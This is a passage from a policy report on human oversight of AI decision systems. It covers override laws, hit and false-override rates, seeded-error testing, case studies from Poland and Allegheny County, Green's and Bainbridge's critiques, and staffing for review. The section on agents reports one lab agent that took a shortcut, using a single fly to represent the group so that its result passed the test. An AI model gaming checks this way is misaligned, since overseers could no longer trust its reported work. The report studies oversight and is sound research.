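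AB 2575 would have raised a similar problem, because it preserved a worker's duty to follow written policies except those that required deference to the AI system. The nurse would argue that a protocol requiring an order for fluids after every alert is such a policy, and the hospital would reply that the protocol is ordinary sepsis care that happens to start with an alert. Legislators could settle this by defining an override to include refusing an action that the employer requires in response to an AI output.

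If she instead gives the fluids against her better judgement and they end up in the patient's lungs, S. 2997 would not protect her for following the output. AB 2575 would have barred discipline based solely on her reliance on the output, and would have stopped the developer and the hospital from arguing that her failure to override it was a superseding cause. It would not have excused her for giving a treatment she believed to be dangerous, since she would still have had to meet the standard of care.

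If she refuses the fluids in California, also reporting the protocol as unsafe may protect her job better than anything in AB 1979. The state's law on health facilities already bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. It presumes retaliation if a hospital that knew of the complaint punishes the person within 120 days.

But even a perfect legal right to refuse the fluids would not let the nurse order another treatment. AB 1979 may help if regulators interpret "reasonable steps" to include providing a physician whom a nurse can reach within minutes when she disagrees with an alert.

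## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

A nurse who has every legal protection and can reach a physician may still miss most of an AI system's mistakes. Her hospital cannot detect this from the override rate, which includes both needed and needless overrides. It needs to measure the share of incorrect outputs that overseers override (the hit rate) and the share of correct outputs that they override (the false-override rate).

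Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and the overseer has a hit rate of 50% and a false-override rate of 5%:

Errors stopped: 0.50 × 200 = 100

Correct outputs spoiled: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490

The overseer overrode 590 outputs, a rate of 5.9%. Someone who rejected 590 outputs at random would have the same override rate but stop only about 12 errors.

### When a review does more good than harm

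In this example, the review prevents 100 missed errors and causes 490 false overrides. It therefore pays only if a missed error costs more than 4.9 times as much as a false override. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-override rate, the cost ratio must exceed:

(1 − e) × F / (e × H)

A missed brain bleed surely does more than 4.9 times as much harm as an unnecessary second look at a scan. For a bank, the losses from making one bad loan and from turning away one good customer may be much closer in size.

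Now suppose the provider improves the system so that only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, and the overseer performs exactly as before. The overseer stops 10 errors and spoils 499 correct outputs, so the ratio has to exceed 49.9. Only 2% of the overrides are now right, compared with 17% before. To bring the ratio back to 4.9 with the same hit rate, the overseer would have to cut the false-override rate from 5% to about 0.5%. A review that was worth having when a company installed a system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the overseers are as good as ever. (These figures leave out the overseer's pay and the delay to every case, which raise the bar further.)

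### Telling errors apart and being ready to act

An overseer who reports few of an AI system's errors may be bad at recognising them or reluctant to act on them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

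The standard model assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. These impressions vary along a bell curve, which sits higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones. The overseer overrides whenever the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

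d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the overseer above, d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.05), which is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not d′. The table shows what this overseer would achieve on the original 10,000 outputs with a stricter or looser cut-off.

| Readiness to override | Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors stopped | Correct outputs spoiled | Cost ratio needed |
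|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 1.02% | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 100 | 490 | 4.9 |
| High | 80% | 21.1% | 160 | 2,068 | 12.9 |

If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, medium readiness to override is the best of the three levels. The overseer who stops 80% of errors does more harm than good, because each extra error stopped brings about 26 extra false overrides.

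Measuring both the hit rate and the false-override rate helps an employer choose a remedy. If both have fallen, overseers have probably become more reluctant to override, perhaps because they fear punishment, and a course on spotting errors will not help much. If the hit rate has fallen but the false-override rate has not, overseers have become worse at telling errors from correct outputs. They may have lost skill, or the system may be making subtler mistakes.

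The bell curves are only an approximation, and a single pair of rates cannot show whether they fit. A tester can learn more by also asking overseers how sure they are that each output is wrong. An overseer who privately puts the chance of an error at 90% but approves the output anyway has noticed the problem and failed to act on it. A test should also score the final decision, because an overseer who recognises a problem may still correct it badly. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which an explanation helped more people see that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average.

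It is harder to test whether overseers catch unfairness, because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of men and 20% of women because fewer of the women hold a required licence. An overseer's decision to flag this gap counts as a hit if the standard is equal recommendation rates, but may be a false alarm if the standard is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

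### Testing with seeded errors

Auditing real cases is a slow way to measure the hit rate. In the first example, the overseer approves 9,410 outputs, and 100 of them are wrong. An expert who rechecked a random 500 of these approvals would find only about five missed errors, whereas seeding errors gives the tester enough to count.

The tester should base the test errors on mistakes the system has made, using incident records and the provider's test results. If all the errors are obvious, the test will overstate how well overseers catch mistakes, so some should be subtle. At least two experts should agree on each right answer beforehand. The test also needs outputs known to be correct, including some that look odd, to measure how often overseers wrongly override the system.

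Seeded cases should arrive through the normal queue at random times, with a complete history and nothing in the file name or layout that marks them as tests. Overseers should know that the employer runs such tests, but not when. Seeded errors should also be rare, because people may look harder once they start finding mistakes. If 0.2% of a system's outputs are wrong, adding 100 seeded errors to 10,000 outputs raises the share of errors to 1.2%. At one seeded error per 1,000 outputs, a test with 100 seeded errors would need 100,000 outputs. Many employers don't have that many outputs, so they will have to pool results over a long period or accept that their test probably overstates everyday performance.

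No real person should be affected by an overseer's answer to a seeded case. The tester can use invented applicants or altered copies of closed cases, but must never change the advice about a live patient. The software has to stop an approved seeded case from triggering a treatment, a payment or a dismissal, and someone outside the team must be able to withdraw the case at once. Afterwards, the tester removes it from the records so that nobody mistakes it for real data. Because seeded cases take up time that real people may need, emergency departments and vehicle control rooms should run these tests in simulators or in sessions with extra staff.

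Soon after the test, overseers should see which errors they missed, what sign would have revealed each one, and which correct outputs they rejected. If nearly everyone misses the same error, the employer should first check the screen, the instructions and the time available.

Small tests give imprecise results. If an overseer catches 50 of 100 seeded errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

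1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098

If an overseer catches 50 of 100 errors planted as a test, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving that margin would take about 400 planted errors. If two overseers each faced 100, their detection rates would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Doctors and a failing AI

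Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well people cope when an AI they believe to be accurate breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, they asked 48 people (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions put the AI's accuracy at 96%, but the researchers lowered it with each block of ten sounds, from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also showed the picture of one recording while playing another, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

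Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. The hit rate there was therefore 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by always following the AI. Their accuracy of 81% means they rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake.

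Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so tiredness probably does not explain the decline. They seem to have abandoned correct answers after seeing bad advice. Answering first did not help these participants catch errors. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

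Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly. Even overseers who correct some errors may therefore never report that a system is failing. The experiment is a limited guide to hospitals, because real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases and doctors can normally examine the patient.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for success: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. An employer should check both. In the first block, participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. In the last block, they easily did better than the AI, which was always wrong, but they would have done better still without it.

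### Overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The middle group could apply for the widest range of help, while the group furthest from finding work got very little. Staff could change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the share below 4%.

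The algorithm was badly designed, so accuracy is an unlikely explanation for such a low override rate. *Are the algorithms misleading* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that they had adjusted the formula to fit assumptions made in advance. The labour ministry calibrated the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people.

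That estimate allows a rough check on the override rate. Suppose a tenth of people moved to another group between versions of the formula, although nothing in their lives had changed. If each person had only one right group, at least one version must have misclassified 5% or more of all unemployed people. Staff who overrode 1% of its results could have corrected at most a fifth of those errors. But the law required only that help be "appropriate", so some people may have fitted either group.

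Staff also disagreed with the system more often than they overrode it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to give a reason for changing a result but not for accepting it. Some case-workers adjusted the answers they entered until the software produced the group they wanted, which would not have shown up in the override statistics.

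The Polish figures therefore show that staff rarely rejected a result openly. They can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-override rate, because nobody established which group each person belonged in. The government decided to scrap the system after Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

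A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare people's decisions with scores known to be wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked some of the highest-risk reports for "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Because of the fault, the tool sometimes calculated scores from wrong data, such as zeros where a family had a record.

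In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a free choice and compared them with those staff had seen.

| What staff saw | Which reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Those the tool should not have marked | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those whose score was too low | Almost 60% |
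| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | Around 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels and 34% of all such labels, so they told wrong labels from correct ones only modestly well. They did better when the score was too low. If choosing to investigate counts as catching such an error, their hit rate was about 60% and their false-alarm rate about 30%. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.8, about half that of the overseer in the worked example. However, reports that deserved a "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the score for risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

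The results of the investigations support the staff's decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the rest. But nobody visited the families that staff decided not to investigate, so we don't know how many children staff wrongly passed over. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor prediction.

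Staff may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. They could have reacted to what the caller told them and ignored the scores. That protects the child just as well, but it doesn't lead anyone to fix the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny staff could still see the correct data in the county's own records and had learned to do the job without the tool. Polish clerks were short of time and worried about their supervisors. These differences may explain why overrides were so much more common in Allegheny, but the jobs also differed. Allegheny staff were never expected to follow the score every time, because it measured one risk among several things they had to consider.

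Frequent overrides can also do harm. Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Walter, studied judges who used risk scores and found that following the algorithm's recommendations would have put considerably fewer people in prison without making the public less safe.

### How the Dagstuhl framework evaluates oversight

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of the 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a template for planning oversight and assessing whether it reduces harm. An organisation fills it in separately for the people who correct individual outputs, those who watch the system over time and those who enforce the rules. For each group, it records the goals and measurable results, such as a lower error rate. It also records what signals the group receives, how often the group checks them, when it should intervene and how it documents its reasons. An auditor can then compare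 the plan with what people do.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template can expose gaps in a plan, but the exercise did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

The seminar's working group on evaluation proposed metrics at several levels, which Langer and colleagues list in their report on the seminar. The examples in the table apply these metrics to the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

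| Level | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, costs, overall success | Cost of the review for each missed bleed it finds |
| Overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental load | Radiologists' hit rate on scans with known errors |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Uncorrected misses per 1,000 scans, with and without a radiologist's check |
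| Support tools | Ability to detect problems, ease of interpretation | Share of simulated scanner faults that the dashboard flags |
| Interventions | Time to resolve a problem, adherence to protocol | Hours from a radiologist's report to the tool's suspension |

Comparing performance with and without oversight matters most, because it shows whether the review is worth having. The other measures help explain a disappointing result. The working group also recommended comparing different designs, such as two versions of a screen, and combining figures with qualitative evidence.

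The framework sets no pass marks and lists how to evaluate oversight among the questions researchers still have to answer. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, checklists take few resources, but oversight that does not work may still pass them. Experiments measure what overseers do, but they need specialists, and their results may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the system. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear.

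That may leave out the cases that most need testing. An overseer with a training certificate and a working stop button passes a checklist even if they catch no errors. It would be better to require an experiment wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar proposal, calling for tests of every high-risk use to find out whether people can both benefit from good advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

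### Using the results without punishing honest overrides

Overseers who think they could lose their job over a test may start approving whatever seems safest, and the test would then make oversight worse. The employer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who sees the results and what consequences they can have.

Managers should expect good oversight to produce many needless overrides. In the worked example, 490 of the overseer's 590 overrides are mistaken, yet the review is clearly worthwhile if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override. If managers disciplined the overseer for each mistake, the overseer would soon stop overriding the system. They should therefore judge an override by whether the overseer had a sensible reason at the time, not by whether the system turned out to be right.

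Individual scores are also too imprecise to rank overseers. Suppose ten overseers each have a true hit rate of 50% and each face 20 seeded errors. The lowest scorer will typically catch six or seven and the highest 13 or 14, although all ten are equally good. If the highest scorer received a bonus and the lowest a warning, the difference would be due to luck.

One workable arrangement gives individual scores only to the overseer and a trainer, and gives managers the results for the whole team. This resembles the Right to Override Act's limits on sharing override data. Overseers should be able to challenge the official answer to a test case, since the tester may be wrong.

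The employer still has to deal with an overseer who cannot do the job, because patients and applicants depend on the review. The trainer could tell a manager about a low score if it stays low in a larger test, after retraining and with a reasonable workload. The manager could then move the overseer to other work without cutting their pay. Approving files without opening them is a different matter, and the employer can prove it from the system's logs without test scores.

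Employers can also use the tests to check whether this arrangement is working. If the hit rate and false-override rate both fall in the months after testing begins, overseers have probably become more afraid to override, and the employer should find out how managers are using the results.

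## Whether the standards can be met in practice

Some scholars think oversight policies require something most people cannot do, so the low override rate in Polish job centres would not surprise them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that staff must keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

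Green makes the empirical claim that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. Green also makes the political claim that requiring it anyway legitimises flawed systems, because it falsely reassures the public and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause.

### Whether people can do the job

Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same researchers, puts that shortfall at 0.35.

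A deployer deciding whether to add an overseer needs to know how a person and an AI working together compare with the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the 2024 analysis that where people were better than the AI, the pair beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, which is a problem for oversight of systems that outperform their overseers.

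Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the pairs showed losses in decision tasks but gains in content creation, and that the 2022–23 experiments showed no overall effect. Oversight usually involves decisions, so the losses are probably the better guide. But average performance is an imperfect measure of a safeguard because it gives trivial and fatal errors the same weight.

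Studies of professionals also support Green, though not completely. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of bail judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that could identify those judges would have good reason to let them override it and to discourage the rest from doing so.

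Overseers may be even worse at catching discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. In Allegheny County, however, hotline staff had their own information about each family, and their decisions with the risk tool showed much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the tool alone would have produced.

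Green's empirical claim therefore holds up well for most people in most of the settings that researchers have tested, but that does not mean nobody can do the job.

### Whether the requirement legitimises bad systems

The political claim is harder to test. Researchers would have to find systems that governments would have rejected without the promise of human review, and none of these studies attempts that.

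Later sources show that lawmakers rely heavily on the promise of human oversight. Tech Policy Press describes keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy, from a White House framework to state bills. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) objects that the AI Act assumes, without giving evidence, that oversight makes AI possible to regulate. Standards bodies then have to define oversight in a way that makes the assumption true. The paper cites Koulu's 2020 warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

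The part about accountability has more support. In Tempe, only the safety driver received a criminal sentence. But SCHUFA lost in court when it blamed the lender for decisions based on its scores, so a company does not always escape responsibility by blaming a human. Legislators can also rule out that defense directly, as California's AB 2575 tried to do, while keeping the human overseer.

The political claim could be true even if overseers were excellent. If Polish clerks had corrected every misclassification, the system would still have given very little help to the people furthest from finding work, because that was the policy. Someone who reviews individual cases can't fix a system with the wrong purpose, and a record of careful reviews might make that system easier to defend. Partly for this reason, Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and its oversight before they adopt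 either.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers often saw the human operator as unreliable and tried to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator was left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

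An operator who takes over from an automated system needs to be more skilled than average, because something has usually gone wrong, but skills fade without practice. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to a sudden failure starts with almost no information.

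Monitoring is also difficult. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

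Bainbridge's most troubling point is that monitoring a computer that decides better than people is "an impossible task". The computer can weigh more factors, faster, than an operator could check as it works, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

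The argument applies most directly to people who monitor a running system, such as the remote operator of a fleet of cars. It is weaker for a radiologist who has to examine every scan anyway. It also assumes that checking a decision requires the same ability as making it, which is often false.

Bainbridge expected operators to keep a substantial role, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Her remedies included short periods of manual control in every shift, practice in simulators, and machines that fail obviously. Where an operator has to follow the computer's reasoning, she proposed making the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Few companies would welcome that last proposal, because they often buy these systems for their speed.

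She also accepted that some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. If a plant can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Agents that act for their users

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, bring these problems to people who were not hired as overseers. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to oversee the agents. An overseer needs to know what the agent can do, observe what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. In the systems Passi and Singh examined, builders mostly supplied ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and requests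 for approval, which are little use to someone who can't tell when to intervene.

One example is Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, which produced a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read it, probably longer than it would take to find the answer with a list of the cities and a map.

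Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by calculating an average for each fly and then for the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

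Watching the agent live adds time pressure, and a serious mistake may be nearly invisible. Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. An agent could shift every label by one video frame because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and the code would still run and produce a plausible graph.

Users can try to prevent such mistakes with better instructions. But brief instructions leave the agent to guess at the method, and spelling out every step requires users to do much of the work they wanted to delegate.

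Passi and Singh ask builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want clear guidance on how to restrict an agent, and displays that pick out the few signs a particular user needs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one researcher in the laboratory already knew that something was wrong if their traces on a graph did not. Organisations that deploy agents should secure access to the logs and decide in advance who may halt an agent or revoke its passwords. They also have to give those people time for the work.

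The laboratory staff were experts running tests with known answers, so their experience shows more about how laborious oversight is than about how often ordinary users fail. People with less expertise and no answer key presumably do worse.

Passi and Singh argue that human oversight will always be necessary. An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. In their view, better agents will fail less often but never stop failing, and rarer failures are harder to notice.

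This shows that agents need some safeguard, but it need not always be a person watching. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Somebody had to know that one fly cannot represent the group, but once the laboratory writes this rule down, software can check that the analysis used every fly. People may be more useful setting such rules and investigating new kinds of failure than approving each step. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

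### Too many decisions and too few people

Even a capable, motivated overseer needs time. Ford School (2025) cites Green's explanation to the Financial Times that overseers work to a tight schedule with many cases. For a system that makes 200,000 decisions a day, with three minutes to review each, the numbers are:

200,000 × 3 minutes = 600,000 minutes = 10,000 hours

10,000 hours / 6 hours per person ≈ 1,670 people

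Weekends and holidays would push the total higher. A company that hired 50 reviewers instead would give them 5.4 seconds per decision.

The cost per decision is a fairer test of whether human review is practical than the size of the workforce it requires. At $40 an hour, a three-minute review costs $2, which is far too much for filtering a spam email but very little for deciding whether someone gets a mortgage. Where the cost is too high, the company can choose to review only some of the decisions.

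The table compares the options on the assumption that 1% of the decisions, or 2,000 a day, are wrong, and that reviewers override half of the wrong decisions they see and 5% of the correct ones. For review by risk, a further assumption is that software flags the riskiest 5% of decisions and that these contain 60% of the errors.

| Decisions reviewed | People needed | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct decisions spoiled |
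|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | 1,670 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Random 2% | 34 | 20 | 1,980 | 198 |
| Riskiest 5% | 84 | 600 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Riskiest 5%, plus random 2% of the rest | 115 | 608 | 1,392 | 629 |

Reviewing a random sample protects very few people, since reviewers never see 98% of the errors. It is still a good way to monitor the system as a whole. If the error rate doubled overnight, reviewers would find about 40 errors in a day instead of 20, an increase too large to be due to chance.

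Reviewing only the decisions flagged as risky stops 60% as many errors as reviewing every decision, with 5% of the staff. It may be the better choice even if staff cost nothing. Full review stops another 400 errors but wrongly overrides another 9,460 correct decisions, so it is worthwhile only if an error does about 24 times as much harm as a needless override. The advantage of reviewing by risk would shrink if the flagged decisions were harder to judge than the rest, as they probably are.

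Review by risk lets the same kinds of mistakes through every day, such as those the AI makes confidently, and these may mostly affect one group of people. Reviewing the extra random sample in the last row stops only eight more errors a day, but after a month it would give a company over 200 examples of what its software misses.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to choose cases, called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts without a person, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate. But a person who may choose only from the set cannot give the right answer if the set omits it.

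Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues that oversight can cover every output or only selected samples. Under the GDPR, a loan refusal that nobody reviewed is still a solely automated decision, even if the bank carefully reviewed others. The bank may then have to review a refusal whenever an applicant demands it, which adds to the workload.

### What better conditions can change

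Defenders of oversight reply that many of the failures come from badly designed jobs. Sterz and colleagues call the research results mixed and list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, from intervention options and training to exhaustion and time pressure. An employer can change most of them. It might, for example, let overseers slow down a system that produces outputs too quickly to follow. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective.

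This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the Polish figures as proof that clerks cannot oversee an algorithm, since Allegheny's staff did better under better conditions. But employers may not make the changes they could make, and training and confidence scores have helped in only some studies. The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, since a defender can always blame the next failure on a condition that nobody fixed.

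Walter puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on oversight. They should use human monitors only where someone has shown that the monitors prevent harm in that particular case. Under this rule, a deployer that improves the conditions cannot count on the improvement until it has tested the result.

The other main reply is that oversight does not have to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, because it cannot address every risk. Suppose an automated check stops 80% of errors and an overseer stops half of the rest:

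1 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

An overseer with a mediocre hit rate halves the number of errors that get through. But if the overseer relaxes because the check exists, and their hit rate is only 20%, the share of errors caught by the check and the overseer together falls to 84%. The errors that get past the check are also likely to be subtle, so a test on ordinary errors would overstate what the overseer adds. This is Bainbridge's problem again, because each new safeguard leaves people with harder errors to catch.

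### Signs that the standard is out of reach

Each deployer has to determine whether the standards can be met for its own system. Gaube and colleagues set out what monitoring and intervention require, including timely information, people who can interpret it, and an available action that addresses the risk. Seven warning signs follow from failures to meet these requirements and from staffing and testing calculations.

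| Sign | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A serious error shows no sign before it does harm | For each foreseeable error, name the sign and who would see it | The agent's log does not record which flies it used |
| Harm arrives before anyone can act | Time overseers in a simulator, from the first sign to a completed intervention | A trading system can lose a fortune in a second |
| The deployer will not employ enough people, even for selective review | Multiply cases by review time and divide by working hours | Review by risk needs 84 people and the budget covers 20 |
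| The best available overseers miss too many errors | Test them with enough time and good tools | The deployer needs a hit rate of 90% and they reach 70% |
| Stopping the system is as dangerous as the error | Rehearse the shutdown and the fallback | No radiologists are free to read scans when the tool is off |
| Nobody can establish the right answer | Ask two experts separately | Good doctors disagree about the treatment |
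| Checking takes as long as doing the work | Time both | A user reads a log for half an hour to check a fact |

A single sign that oversight is ineffective can be enough to conclude that it is. For example, an overseer who notices every error still prevents none if it is always too late to act. But the sign must concern an error that matters. A hospital can do without oversight of a tool's trivial mistakes if its radiologists reliably catch the dangerous ones.

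The last sign is different, because a person could still do the checking. But the deployer would save nothing by using the system, and would be under constant pressure to shorten the review until it became a formality.

A poor test result is weaker evidence that the job is impossible if the reviewers were tested under bad conditions. If reviewers with 54 seconds per case miss most errors, the deployer should give them three minutes and test them again before drawing that conclusion. It should set a date for the second test, or it could keep promising improvements for years while the system runs.

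Until overseers meet the standards, the deployer should judge the system's safety as if it had no overseers. If the system is safe enough, the deployer can run it without pretending that anyone reviews it. Otherwise, the deployer should restrict it to cases that people can check, find another safeguard that works, or leave it switched off.

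## Institutional alternatives to the individual overseer

When one person cannot catch a system's errors, an organisation can add reviewers, bring in outsiders, compensate the people harmed or decide not to use the system. Each option shifts the judgement to other people, who can also be rushed, badly informed or afraid.

A hypothetical benefits office uses software that recommends refusing 200 claims a week, and 20 of these recommendations are wrong. The caseworker who reviews them overturns 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones. Each week, 12 people lose money they are entitled to and 9 get money they are not. The table shows what the office could do about these errors.

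| Arrangement | Main cost | Who still has to judge | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public approval before use | Months of testing and delay | Councillors or regulators | Clear test results and independent technical advice |
| Panel or second reviewer | More staff time on every case | Caseworkers | Expertise, and a chance to decide before hearing a colleague's view |
| Independent audit | Experts' time, and errors that continue until the audit ends | Auditors, and managers who act on their findings | Full records, and income that does not depend on the result |
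| Liability for the office or the provider | Damages, legal fees and years of waiting | Judges | Evidence of how the office reached its decision |
| Refusal to deploy | Whatever good the system would have done | Leaders who decide, and caseworkers who do the work by hand | A fair comparison with unaided work, and enough staff |

### Making the agency prove its case first

Green doubts that most people can do the oversight that policies assign to them, and wants to shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a written report and get public approval.

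The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable. Green argues for "red lines" around uses such as police facial recognition, which would be unjust even if it were more accurate. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put such a system into use.

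If the use is acceptable, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. A decision needs discretion when someone must weigh vague or conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed tests on the task in question, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The tests should be stricter where errors do more harm. Green combines the two questions like this:

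| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

Checking whether a claimant's income is below the limit needs almost no discretion, so the benefits office might automate it. The office might leave caseworkers to decide whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment, which needs a lot of discretion.

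*Wisconsin v. Loomis* shows what can go wrong when nobody settles in advance what role an algorithm should play in a decision. The state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it may not change any sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

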